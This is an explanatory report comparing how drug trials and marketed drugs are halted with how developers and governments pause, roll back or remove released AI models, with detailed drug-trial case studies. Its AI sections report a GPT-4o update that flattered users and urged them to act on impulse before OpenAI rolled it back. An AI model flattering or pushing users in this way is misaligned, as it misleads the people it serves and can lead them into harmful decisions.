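# Halting drug trials and pulling back released AI models: who can stop them, how fast, and what can be undone

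## What is being stopped: drug trials, marketed drugs and released AI models

Drug companies and regulators stop human trials when a treatment looks too dangerous or plainly does not work, and they take medicines off the market for similar reasons. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do something comparable with the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by pausing releases, going back to older versions and switching models off. In June 2026 a US government order took two released models offline. In this report, a halt is any such stop to people's exposure, temporary or final, in either field. How much a halt can achieve depends a good deal on how many people the product has already reached, and drugs and AI models reach people in very different ways.

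### How a drug reaches patients

Before anyone in the United States may test an unapproved drug on people, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The IND contains results from animal studies, manufacturing details, data from any earlier human research, and the protocols, which are the written study plans. FDA has 30 days to review the application, according to *Step 3*, the part of its public guide to drug development that covers research in people. If reviewers find a serious enough problem, they impose a clinical hold, which delays the study. Holds are rare, and more often FDA sends comments and lets the sponsor go ahead.

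Testing then runs through three phases, usually in order, though they may overlap. *Phases of an investigation*, in the federal regulations (eCFR), puts a typical Phase 1 at 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Investigators give them increasing doses, watch for side effects and measure what the body does with the drug. In Phase 2, investigators give the drug to people who have the disease, generally no more than several hundred, to test whether it works and identify its common short-term side effects. In Phase 3, several hundred to several thousand people take it, so that FDA can weigh benefit against risk and physicians can get proper instructions on the label. Some programmes are much larger, and *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, in the MSD Manuals medical reference, gives a Phase 3 range of 300 to 30,000 people. According to FDA, a single study lasts several months in Phase 1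 and one to four years in Phase 3.

The increase in trial size matters because small trials are unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in a thousand, a Phase 1 trial with 80 subjects has about an 8% chance of producing at least one case, while a Phase 3 trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a 95% chance. Starting with small trials limits how many people are exposed while investigators know least about the drug, but some harms may go undetected until the larger trials.

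About six or seven of every hundred drugs that start trials get through all three phases, based on FDA's estimates that about 70% move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25% to 30% from Phase 3. Since holds are rare, most of the other drugs' trials end without an order from FDA. Before applying to sell a drug, a sponsor needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. FDA's review then takes roughly another six months to a year, according to the MSD Manuals.

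Once a drug is approved, doctors can prescribe it to any number of patients outside trials, while follow-up studies, known as Phase 4, may enrol several thousand volunteers. The definitions in the eCFR do not count the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice as an experiment. An order that suspends a trial therefore does not remove the drug from pharmacies, and taking an approved drug away from patients requires a different kind of halt.

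### How an AI model reaches users

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training until the model gives useful output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model, describes how such updates reached ChatGPT users at the time. Engineers took a base model that had finished its main training and trained it further on good answers written by people or other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered a prompt, a set of reward signals scored the answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, among other things, and the importance given to each shaped how the finished model behaved.

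A candidate model then went through several checks inside the company. Staff ran it on fixed sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced testers talked to it for a while to catch problems that scores might miss. Safety evaluations mostly covered what a malicious user could do with it, and for the most advanced models OpenAI also tested whether the release could enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If these checks went well, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to two versions, and then released it to everyone.

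The A/B test is the closest AI equivalent to an early-phase trial, because a few people use the product before most others do, but it gathers far less information about each person. OpenAI looked at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Investigators in a Phase 1 study follow each of their few dozen subjects closely and look for harm from the start. The move from testing to general release is also much faster in AI. OpenAI began the full rollout of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 and finished it the next day, whereas a drug takes years to get from its first few dozen subjects to general sale.

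Developers also update AI models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Anyone investigating a harm therefore has to establish which version of a model the user had. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, so side-effect reports from different years concern the same substance.

Some AI models are offered to a limited group before general release, and some are never released more widely. Anthropic first offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to a handful of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Like trial subjects, these partners are few and known to the developer. But a partner organisation may have many employees using the model, and the purpose of limited access is often as much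 to get useful work done as to learn about risk.

What a developer can later take back depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight, and on whether the developer is withdrawing the model itself or a feature built on it. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or a cloud partner, and the operator can stop answering users' requests. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer does. A company can remove a feature, such as a voice assistant or a photo-editing tool, and leave the model running, or it can replace the model under a feature that looks unchanged to users. It can also change the systems around a model, for instance by adding a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs), which may reduce a danger without halting anything.

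### The kinds of halt

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to a sponsor to delay a proposed study or suspend an ongoing one. Unreasonable risk to the subjects is the best known of several legal grounds. If the study has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it has, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects, and FDA expects those already enrolled to stop taking the drug unless it permits them to continue for their own safety. A partial hold covers only some studies, doses or patients, so one trial of a drug can stop while another continues. Termination permanently ends a trial or an IND before its planned completion. FDA may also move an IND to inactive status, which falls between a hold and termination, when every study under it has been on hold for a year or longer. Market withdrawal removes an approved drug from sale.

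AI has no comparable legal vocabulary, and companies choose their own terms for what they do. Here, "pullback" means pausing, rolling back or removing a model or feature after release. In a pause, the developer cuts off access but intends to restore it. In a rollback, it replaces the released version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. In a removal, it withdraws the model or feature with no plan to bring it back. The term excludes the cancellation of a model before release and the routine retirement of old models on dates companies announce in advance, generally because newer models have replaced them.

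| What the halt stops | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure that has not yet begun | Clinical hold on a proposed study | Cancellation by the developer; no standing counterpart to FDA's order |
| Exposure under way, perhaps for a time | Clinical hold on an ongoing study | Pause |
| Exposure for some people or uses only | Partial hold | Access for selected customers only, or removal of one feature |
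| The newest version only | No close counterpart | Rollback |
| A trial, permanently | Termination | No exact counterpart; the end of a limited release comes closest |
| A product in general use | Market withdrawal | Removal |
| An ageing product, for business reasons | Commercial discontinuation | Planned retirement |

These pairs match only loosely. A rollback in particular has no good equivalent in medicine, because users of a withdrawn update have a working product within a day or so, while patients who lose a drug have to find another treatment or go without.

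AI models have no counterpart to the clinical hold, but that may change. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would apply only to models already running, whereas FDA can also stop a trial before the first dose.

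### Who decides that exposure may begin

The main structural difference between the fields is that a drug needs permission before anyone is exposed to it, while most AI models have been released on their developer's own decision. A sponsor must submit its evidence and plans before testing a drug, so FDA knows before any halt what the sponsor is giving, to roughly how many people and at what dose. A government that wants to halt an AI model may first have to gather comparable information.

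US policy on AI has been voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The framework covers only models whose cyber capabilities pass a government-set threshold. FDA also has 30 days to review an IND, but its review can end in a hold. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

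By May 2026 every major US developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) had voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In September six companies signed a further voluntary accord with the White House, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, among other subjects (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, shows that these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Third Way, another think tank, objects in *Check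 Before Launch* that a developer can withdraw from the voluntary evaluations at any time.

Practice since June 2026 has been less voluntary than the executive order suggests. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request. OpenAI said it did not think this should become the long-term default. Anthropic had already taken two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let it return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. CNBC made a stronger claim in July in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people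 familiar with the matter, but a White House official told the network that the government does not provide approvals for releases.

Outsiders have had trouble judging between these accounts. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By early December, three bills in Congress would have given the government power to block dangerous models, but none had become law. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That seems a fair description for a few of the most capable models, but developers still decide whether to release the rest.

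### Three questions about reversibility

Once harm appears, how reversible an exposure is depends on three separate things: whether anyone can stop the exposure, undo its effects, and find the people it harmed.

A trial site can cancel a participant's next dose, but the last one stays in the body until the body clears it, and some treatments consist of a single dose. The operator of a hosted model can cut off or replace it quickly. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. The developer of an open-weight model can do little beyond taking down its own download page.

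Stopping a drug or an AI model does not always undo its effects. A rash may fade after a patient's last tablet, but liver damage can be permanent even if the drug is stopped just as promptly. When OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o, users stopped receiving answers that flattered them or urged them to act on impulse, but anyone who had already acted on such an answer still had to live with the result. Here, "residual exposure" means whatever remains after a halt, including lasting effects and surviving copies of a model.

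Finding the people harmed depends on records and on latency, the time between exposure and when the harm can be detected. Investigators in a trial have a medical file for every subject and can call them back in. Once a drug is on sale, its users are spread across thousands of doctors and pharmacies. The provider of a hosted model may have accounts and logs, but the logs do not show what people did after closing the window. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it. AI can also harm people who never used it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients whose records leak do not appear in any list of the model's customers.

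## How a drug trial is stopped: clinical holds and terminations

A decision to stop a drug trial can reach everyone taking the drug within days, because the sponsor knows which clinics have it and the clinics know who their subjects are. FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold or, as a later resort, by terminating the investigational new drug application (IND). The sponsor can also stop the trial without an FDA order.

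### Grounds for a hold

FDA's power to impose a hold comes from section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 21 CFR 312.42. The text in the eCFR gives five grounds for holding a Phase 1 study:

- The study exposes subjects, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators named in the IND lack the training and experience to run it.
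- The investigator brochure, in which the sponsor summarises the evidence on the drug for the doctors running the trial, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND contains too little information for FDA to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the study excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

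FDA can put a trial on hold for lack of information about a drug's risks, without showing that the drug is dangerous. FDA's examples of what prompts a hold in practice include impurities that the sponsor has not characterised well enough to judge whether they are harmful, and animal studies that do not support the dose and duration planned for people. Another is a plan to dose every subject at the same time when the drug could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

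Chemistry and manufacturing problems were the most common reason for holds on new INDs in fiscal 2013, ahead of clinical and toxicology concerns. The five grounds for a hold do not mention manufacturing, but when FDA issued the rule in 1987, it explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that a manufacturing fault counts as an unreasonable risk if it is serious enough to endanger subjects.

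In Phases 2 and 3, FDA can use any of these grounds, and also the ground that the study's plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". When FDA proposed this, several commenters argued that it had no mandate to stop a study just because it thought the science was poor. Another wanted the same ground in Phase 1, arguing that nobody can judge a study's safety without judging its design. FDA replied to the first group that people in a trial that cannot answer its question run risks for nothing. It kept the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself. It left Phase 1 design to sponsors to avoid obstructing early research, and accepted that a few badly designed studies might go ahead as a result.

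FDA has additional grounds for holding studies that lack a proper control group, and some have little to do with danger. For instance, it can hold such a study because the study is drawing patients away from a controlled trial, or because another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. In those two situations, FDA ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment, and people already taking the drug can keep taking it.

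### From first concern to written order

Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It has little time to do this for a new IND, because the application takes effect automatically 30 days after FDA receives it. A reviewer who still has a serious question on the last day must either let dosing begin or impose a hold. FDA's biologics centre, which regulates vaccines and gene therapies, tells its staff to aim to request missing information by day 21 so that the sponsor has time to answer (*SOPP 8201*, 2026).

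Sponsors have complained that the questions come later than that. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, said in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. The automatic start was meant to keep research moving, but it also gives FDA a reason to impose holds to get more time.

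The director of the FDA division that reviews the type of drug being tested decides whether to impose a hold. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's internal procedure, forbids delegating this power to anyone below the director. The director needs no court order or hearing, and FDA can deliver the hold by telephone. During the call, FDA must identify the studies covered and briefly explain the reason for the hold. If the reason is that one of several investigators is unqualified, FDA ordinarily stops only that investigator's study.

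Some comments on the proposed rule asked for more protection for sponsors. One commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and the right to speak to the responsible official first. Another proposed that a hold not based on safety take effect only after the sponsor had used up every appeal. FDA refused both, saying that reviewers had only 30 days to judge a new study and that a sponsor could significantly change an ongoing one without telling FDA in advance.

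FDA must send the sponsor a written explanation of a hold as soon as possible and within 30 days. It first proposed 15 days, then decided that might be too short for a complete account. The letter gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor should take. The public usually learns of a hold only if the sponsor discloses it. The trial stays stopped until FDA says it may proceed, normally after the sponsor submits a complete response, which FDA then has 30 days to review.

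A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider, and at least one has gone to court. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on its treatment for two eye diseases, arguing that FDA had given no warning and no reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020, according to Pink Sheet.

FDA may declare an IND inactive after a year on hold, but it must first notify the sponsor, which has 30 days to argue against the change. If the IND becomes inactive, the sponsor must take back or dispose of all stocks of the drug. To reactivate the IND, the sponsor has to submit a new plan and again wait up to 30 days. FDA may terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years.

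### People who have already had the drug

Subjects must normally stop taking the drug during a hold. FDA can let them continue for their own safety, but the regulation does not specify when it should. *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the test as whether the potential benefits of continued treatment outweigh the risks. A cancer patient whose tumour is shrinking might meet this test, but a healthy volunteer normally would not, because they get no medical benefit from the drug.

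People who have received a gene therapy or a one-time injection cannot come off the drug, so a hold in these trials mainly protects those who have not yet been treated.

### Termination of an IND

Termination goes further than a hold. Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, the sponsor must end every study under the IND and recall all unused supplies of the drug or otherwise provide for their disposal. The section on holds contains no such requirement, so a clinic may still have the drug in its pharmacy while a study is on hold. A recall is practical because the sponsor knows which investigators it shipped the drug to.

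Some of the grounds for termination are the same as those for a hold, but many concern the sponsor's conduct. FDA can propose to terminate an IND if it contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or if the sponsor is promoting the drug commercially or failed to report serious and unexpected side effects promptly. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also propose termination if there is convincing evidence that the drug does not work. Lack of effectiveness is not a listed ground for holding a controlled trial, but FDA can hold an uncontrolled study if better trials strongly suggest that the drug is ineffective.

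Terminating an IND takes longer than imposing a hold. FDA writes to the sponsor proposing termination and allows 30 days for a correction or explanation. If the sponsor does not respond, FDA terminates the IND. If FDA does not accept the response, the sponsor has 10 days to request a hearing. When there is "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", the director of FDA's drug or biologics centre can terminate the IND immediately by written notice and offer a hearing afterwards. The director can later reinstate the IND if the sponsor removes the danger.

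FDA generally proposes a termination only after informal talks or, where appropriate, a hold. Dosing may therefore have already stopped, in which case the sponsor can contest the proposal without putting more subjects at risk.

### When the sponsor stops first

A sponsor may withdraw its IND at any time and for any reason. Withdrawal ends all studies under the IND. If the reason is safety, the sponsor must promptly tell FDA, the investigators and the review boards that oversee the trial's ethics.

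A sponsor that determines its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the studies that present the risk as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after making that determination, according to the eCFR. Reaching that determination can take a long time. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* records that Orum Therapeutics ended a Phase 1 cancer study in April 2025, after first reporting a patient's death in November 2024. A sponsor can pause dosing while it investigates, but the five-day limit does not require it to.

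The best-known case of a sponsor stopping a trial early is probably Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL ("good") cholesterol. Pfizer hoped the drug would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The randomised trial, called ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib while the other half took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which, but an independent safety board could compare deaths in the two groups during the trial.

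On December 2, 2006, Pfizer stopped the trial on the board's recommendation, after 82 patients taking torcetrapib and 51 not taking it had died. Philip Barter and colleagues published the final figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007: 93 deaths among 7,533 patients on torcetrapib and 59 among 7,534 on atorvastatin alone. More patients died on torcetrapib even though it raised HDL by about 72%, as Pfizer had intended.

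A smaller trial would almost certainly have missed this. The death rates were about 1.2% and 0.8%, so with 300 patients in each group, followed for as long, there would have been roughly four deaths in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The board could see the harm only after thousands of patients had taken the drug. Pfizer could then prevent further doses, but the 34 excess deaths had already happened.

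Sponsors end many more trials than FDA does. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counted 1,002 industry trials terminated in 2025 and 4,364 that finished or reached their main endpoints. Terminations were down from 1,153 in 2024. Only some of these were safety stops, since companies also end trials when a drug does not work, too few people enrol or money runs out.

### How common holds are

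In fiscal 2013, FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold during the 30-day review. More than half of the 125 became active within a year.

Counts that include holds on ongoing research are higher, but they differ. The *Wall Street Journal* found 747 holds in 2022 up to mid-December, compared with an average of 664 a year in 2017–2021 and 557 a year in the five years before that, according to an excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to*. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported 380 holds by the drug centre in fiscal 2022, of which 121 were partial, and 115 by the biologics centre in calendar 2022, for a total of 495. The gap of about 250 is unexplained, and the difference between fiscal and calendar years can hardly account for it.

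The *Journal* attributed the increase to the industry's move into less-proven technologies such as gene therapy. Pink Sheet's figures fit that explanation poorly, at least for the later years. Holds on gene and cell therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, while the drug centre's holds rose from 234 to 380, the most in 12 years. Growth in research explains some of the rise but probably not all of it. The *Journal* found that holds grew by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications grew by 43%, according to Awesome Capital (2024), an investment blog.

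More recent evidence is patchy. The biologics centre had imposed 65 holds in 2023 by August, and an official there said in September 2024 that its holds had fallen in recent years, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2024). The drug centre received 1,960 new INDs in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. If the 2013 rate still applied, about 175 of those would have begun on hold, but the true number may well be higher because the centre's holds had increased so much by 2022.

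Most holds seem to come before anyone in the affected study has taken the drug. The clearest evidence is a 2020 FDA analysis, summarised by Awesome Capital, of 956 cancer products with INDs submitted from 2014 to 2017. FDA had put 75 of them on hold, two thirds of those before a Phase 1 study began. The share is less certain for drugs in general. The drug centre issued 125 holds on new INDs in fiscal 2013. These were at most about 63% of that year's holds, because the centre's annual total never fell below 198 in the 12 years to 2022. Some of the other holds would have blocked new studies under existing INDs, where people might have taken the drug in an earlier study but not yet in the new one.

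If FDA imposes a hold before the first dose, no participant is left with any exposure to the drug. The hold still delays a treatment that may turn out to be good, and critics who say FDA imposes holds too easily have this delay in mind.

### Do holds stop useful work on thin evidence?

One commenter on the proposed rule for holds told FDA not to interrupt an expensive study without a well-founded concern for safety. In March 2023, two members of Congress complained in a letter to FDA's biologics centre that it seemed to be holding some gene and cell therapies over issues it might have resolved by talking to the sponsors.

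In September 2024, Moderna began a Phase 3 trial of a vaccine against norovirus, which causes vomiting and diarrhoea. No norovirus vaccine has been approved. The company planned to enrol about 25,000 adults, most of them 60 or older. On February 14, 2025, it disclosed that the FDA had put the trial on hold after one participant developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

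Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, told investors that some cases of the syndrome were to be expected, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna’s norovirus vaccine trial placed on FDA hold*. He said it occurs in about one or two people per 100,000 each year, usually older adults, and that the company had enrolled more than 250,000 people in its studies over the previous couple of years. Those rates partly support his point, since in 25,000 people followed for a year they give a 22% to 39% chance of at least one case even if the vaccine is harmless.

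The timing makes coincidence less likely. A Moderna executive said the case came relatively soon after vaccination, although the cause was difficult to establish, according to Nasim (2025), in *Setback for Moderna*. If half of the 25,000 received the vaccine and "soon" meant within six weeks, the chance of a coincidental case among them in that window is about 1% to 3%. This calculation is biased against the vaccine, since it picks the window after the event and plenty of other rare illnesses would have caused similar alarm. But FDA also had a precedent, because Guillain-Barré syndrome had appeared in trials of Pfizer's and GSK's vaccines against RSV, another virus.

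Hoge said Moderna had already decided to pause its own activities when it identified the case, so the hold interrupted less than it otherwise would have. Moderna had also finished enrolling in the Northern Hemisphere by the time of the hold and expected no delay to its results. When a sponsor has reported a safety stop of this kind, the biologics centre's current procedure lets staff impose a hold without first trying to resolve the issue. Once the hold is in place, the sponsor can no longer restart on its own judgment.

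By May 1, 2025, FDA had lifted the hold and Moderna was enrolling people in the Southern Hemisphere, as Hoge told investors in Refinitiv's *Q1 2025 Moderna Inc Earnings Call* (2025). Hoge did not say in the prepared remarks what had satisfied the agency. The trial later had a different problem, as too few participants caught norovirus. It missed the statistical bar for early success in an interim analysis that Moderna announced with its second-quarter results in 2026, but it is continuing, according to CIDRAP's *No early success for Moderna’s norovirus vaccine in phase 3 trial*. Clinical Trials Arena put enrolment at 37,864 adults at 283 sites, well above the original target, with another group still to come. Judging by those numbers, the hold seems to have done little lasting damage.

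Novavax also announced a hold on the trial of its combined COVID-19 and influenza vaccine in October 2024, after one participant reported symptoms of nerve damage. FDA lifted the hold the next month. By then Novavax had changed the diagnosis to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive disease of the nerves, and said the vaccine was not responsible, according to ASCP's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold On Novavax's Trial Of Combination COVID-Influenza Vaccine* (2024). The evidence in both cases was limited, but waiting for more would have meant vaccinating more people.

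The objection is stronger when a hold lasts a long time. FDA kept a partial hold on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease for a year, starting in December 2021. Rapt Therapeutics was a few months from the main results of a Phase 2 eczema trial when FDA put its drug on hold in February 2024. BioWorld reports that the company gave up on the drug for both eczema and asthma that November.

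## First-in-human trials that went wrong and what was halted

In a drug's first human trial, choices the sponsor makes before the trial starts, such as the size of the first dose and the time between dosing one volunteer and the next, largely determine how many people a halt can protect. In London in 2006 and in Rennes, France, in 2016, investigators did not learn that a drug was dangerous until a whole group of healthy volunteers had taken it. In Pennsylvania in 1999, researchers had warnings that could have led them to stop their trial before an 18-year-old participant died.

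### TGN1412: six men in one hour

TGN1412 was an antibody that stimulated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to CD28, a receptor on their surface. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On March 13, 2006, a contractor, Parexel, began the first human trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), staff gave the first infusion at 8:00 and another every 10 minutes, and the last of the six men to get TGN1412 received it at 9:00.

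The doctors who treated the men reported that five of the six developed severe headaches between 50 and 90 minutes after the infusion, along with back pain, shivering and vomiting (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*). Blood pressure dropped in all six after about four hours. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory proteins, and within 12 to 16 hours the men's lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Some of the damage was permanent, and surgeons had to amputate fingers and toes (Wilkinson, 2006, *Duff reports on clinical trial safety*).

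Even an alert doctor could have prevented little harm by halting the trial that morning. If the first man's headache came on as quickly as anyone's did, it began at about 8:50, when staff were already infusing the fifth man, so stopping at once would have spared only the sixth. With two hours between volunteers, staff would have seen the first man's headache and shivering before treating anyone else, though they might have mistaken these for a passing reaction. With a full day between volunteers, the danger would have been obvious, and one man would have become seriously ill instead of six.

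The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), suspended the trial the next day. This protected people because TeGenero had planned to give the drug to six men in each of three more groups, at 5, 20 and 50 times the first dose. The plan required at least 14 days between groups but only 10 minutes between men in the same group. The MHRA also found six first-in-human studies of higher-risk drugs that it had approved or was considering but that had not started. All six sponsors agreed to suspend them until the agency had expert advice.

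The decision to stop required little statistical analysis. All six men on the drug reacted and neither man on placebo did, and a standard test gives a 3.6% probability of a split that extreme by chance. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that the evidence was much stronger than this figure suggests, because healthy people on placebo almost never develop such reactions and all six men fell ill soon after the infusion. By contrast, the safety board for Pfizer's torcetrapib trial needed thousands of patients to detect the extra deaths.

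### How TeGenero arrived at the dose

The six men received 0.1 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight. TeGenero had started from studies in monkeys and worked down, in steps that Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, set out for an industry taskforce after the trial:

| Step | Dose (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose that caused no observed harm in monkeys | 50 |
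| Equivalent human dose, scaled by body surface area | 16 |
| After the usual tenfold safety factor | 1.6 |
| After the 160-fold factor that TeGenero used instead | 0.1 |

The starting dose looks very cautious on paper. It was 16 times lower than the usual method would have allowed, and 500 times lower than a dose that monkeys had tolerated weekly for a month.

Sims compared it with a dose based on the smallest biological effect the drug was likely to have in people. A man weighing 70 kg who receives 0.1 mg/kg gets 7 mg of antibody. Spread through about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar (nM). TGN1412 fills half of the CD28 receptors at a concentration of 1.88 nM, and the share it fills at any concentration C is roughly:

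C ÷ (C + 1.88)

At 18.7 nM, the formula gives a receptor occupancy of about 90%, so the first dose, which was meant to be low, probably acted on nearly every receptor it could reach. That can be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, as FDA slides also note, but TGN1412 activated its receptor. For drugs that do this, Sims suggested occupying no more than 10% of receptors. The formula gives 10% at about 0.21 nM, which corresponds to a dose of roughly 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

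A separate estimate was similar. The mouse antibody from which TeGenero derived TGN1412 made human T cells multiply in the laboratory at a concentration equivalent to about 0.003 mg/kg. Nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength, so this was only a rough guide, but it still suggested a dose far below 0.1 mg/kg.

TeGenero's monkey calculation failed because it assumed that the drug was about as potent in monkeys as in people, with no adjustment for differences between the species. Even a large safety factor cannot reliably make up for using an animal that barely responds to the drug. Scientists later attributed the monkeys' tolerance to differences in where the two species carry CD28, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design.

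Accounts differ on how much warning the animal studies gave. Suntharalingam and colleagues wrote that the earlier studies had shown no cytokine release of this type, but the Royal Statistical Society noted that TeGenero's brochure recorded peaks in two cytokines within about two hours of dosing monkeys. TeGenero had considered the possibility of a cytokine reaction, since an immunologist writing on its notepaper told the ethics committee that the risk was low but that nobody could rule it out completely. Neither the ethics committee nor MHRA's medical assessor questioned the interval between volunteers, although eight men were to receive their infusions within two hours.

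A lower starting dose alone would not have made the trial safe. As Sims pointed out, investigators who keep raising the dose will eventually reach the range in which the drug acts. If TeGenero had started at 0.001 mg/kg and multiplied the dose by five each time, the fourth group would have received slightly more than the men at Northwick Park did. Milder symptoms might well have appeared in an earlier group. Otherwise, six men in the fourth group could have had the same reaction within an hour.

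### BIA 10-2474: one more dose

The Rennes trial was more gradual. BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The Portuguese company Bial hoped the drug would relieve nerve pain and hired Biotrial, a research centre in Rennes, to test it. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016) recount in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* that volunteers took single doses that rose to 100 mg, and others took part in a study of how food affects the drug, all without a serious reaction. Biotrial then tested repeated daily doses.

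In the group that fell ill, six people took 50 mg a day and two took a placebo, according to HealthDay (2016). Four of the six agreed to let their doctors publish their cases. Three of them developed a rapidly worsening neurological illness, starting on the fifth day. They had severe memory problems and trouble coordinating movement, and scans showed damage deep in the brain (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, in *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase*). Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016) reports that all six who took the drug went to hospital. One died there, and four of the others had brain damage.

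The man who died was the first to go to hospital, on January 10, 2016. Biotrial then gave the other volunteers another dose before stopping the trial, which fits Mallet and colleagues' count of "5 or 6 daily doses" per person.

A prompt halt could not have saved the volunteer who died. It would have limited the other five to a total of 250 mg instead of 300 mg, and it is hard to say how much brain damage that would have prevented. FAAH had still not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, so the drug would have kept acting for days anyway. But the expert committee appointed by ANSM, the French medicines agency, suspected that the drug had gradually built up in the brain (Le Quotidien du Médecin (2016)). If so, the last dose may have done more harm than earlier ones. Biotrial should have waited either way, because the healthy volunteers had nothing to gain from another dose and someone taking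 the same amount had just gone to hospital.

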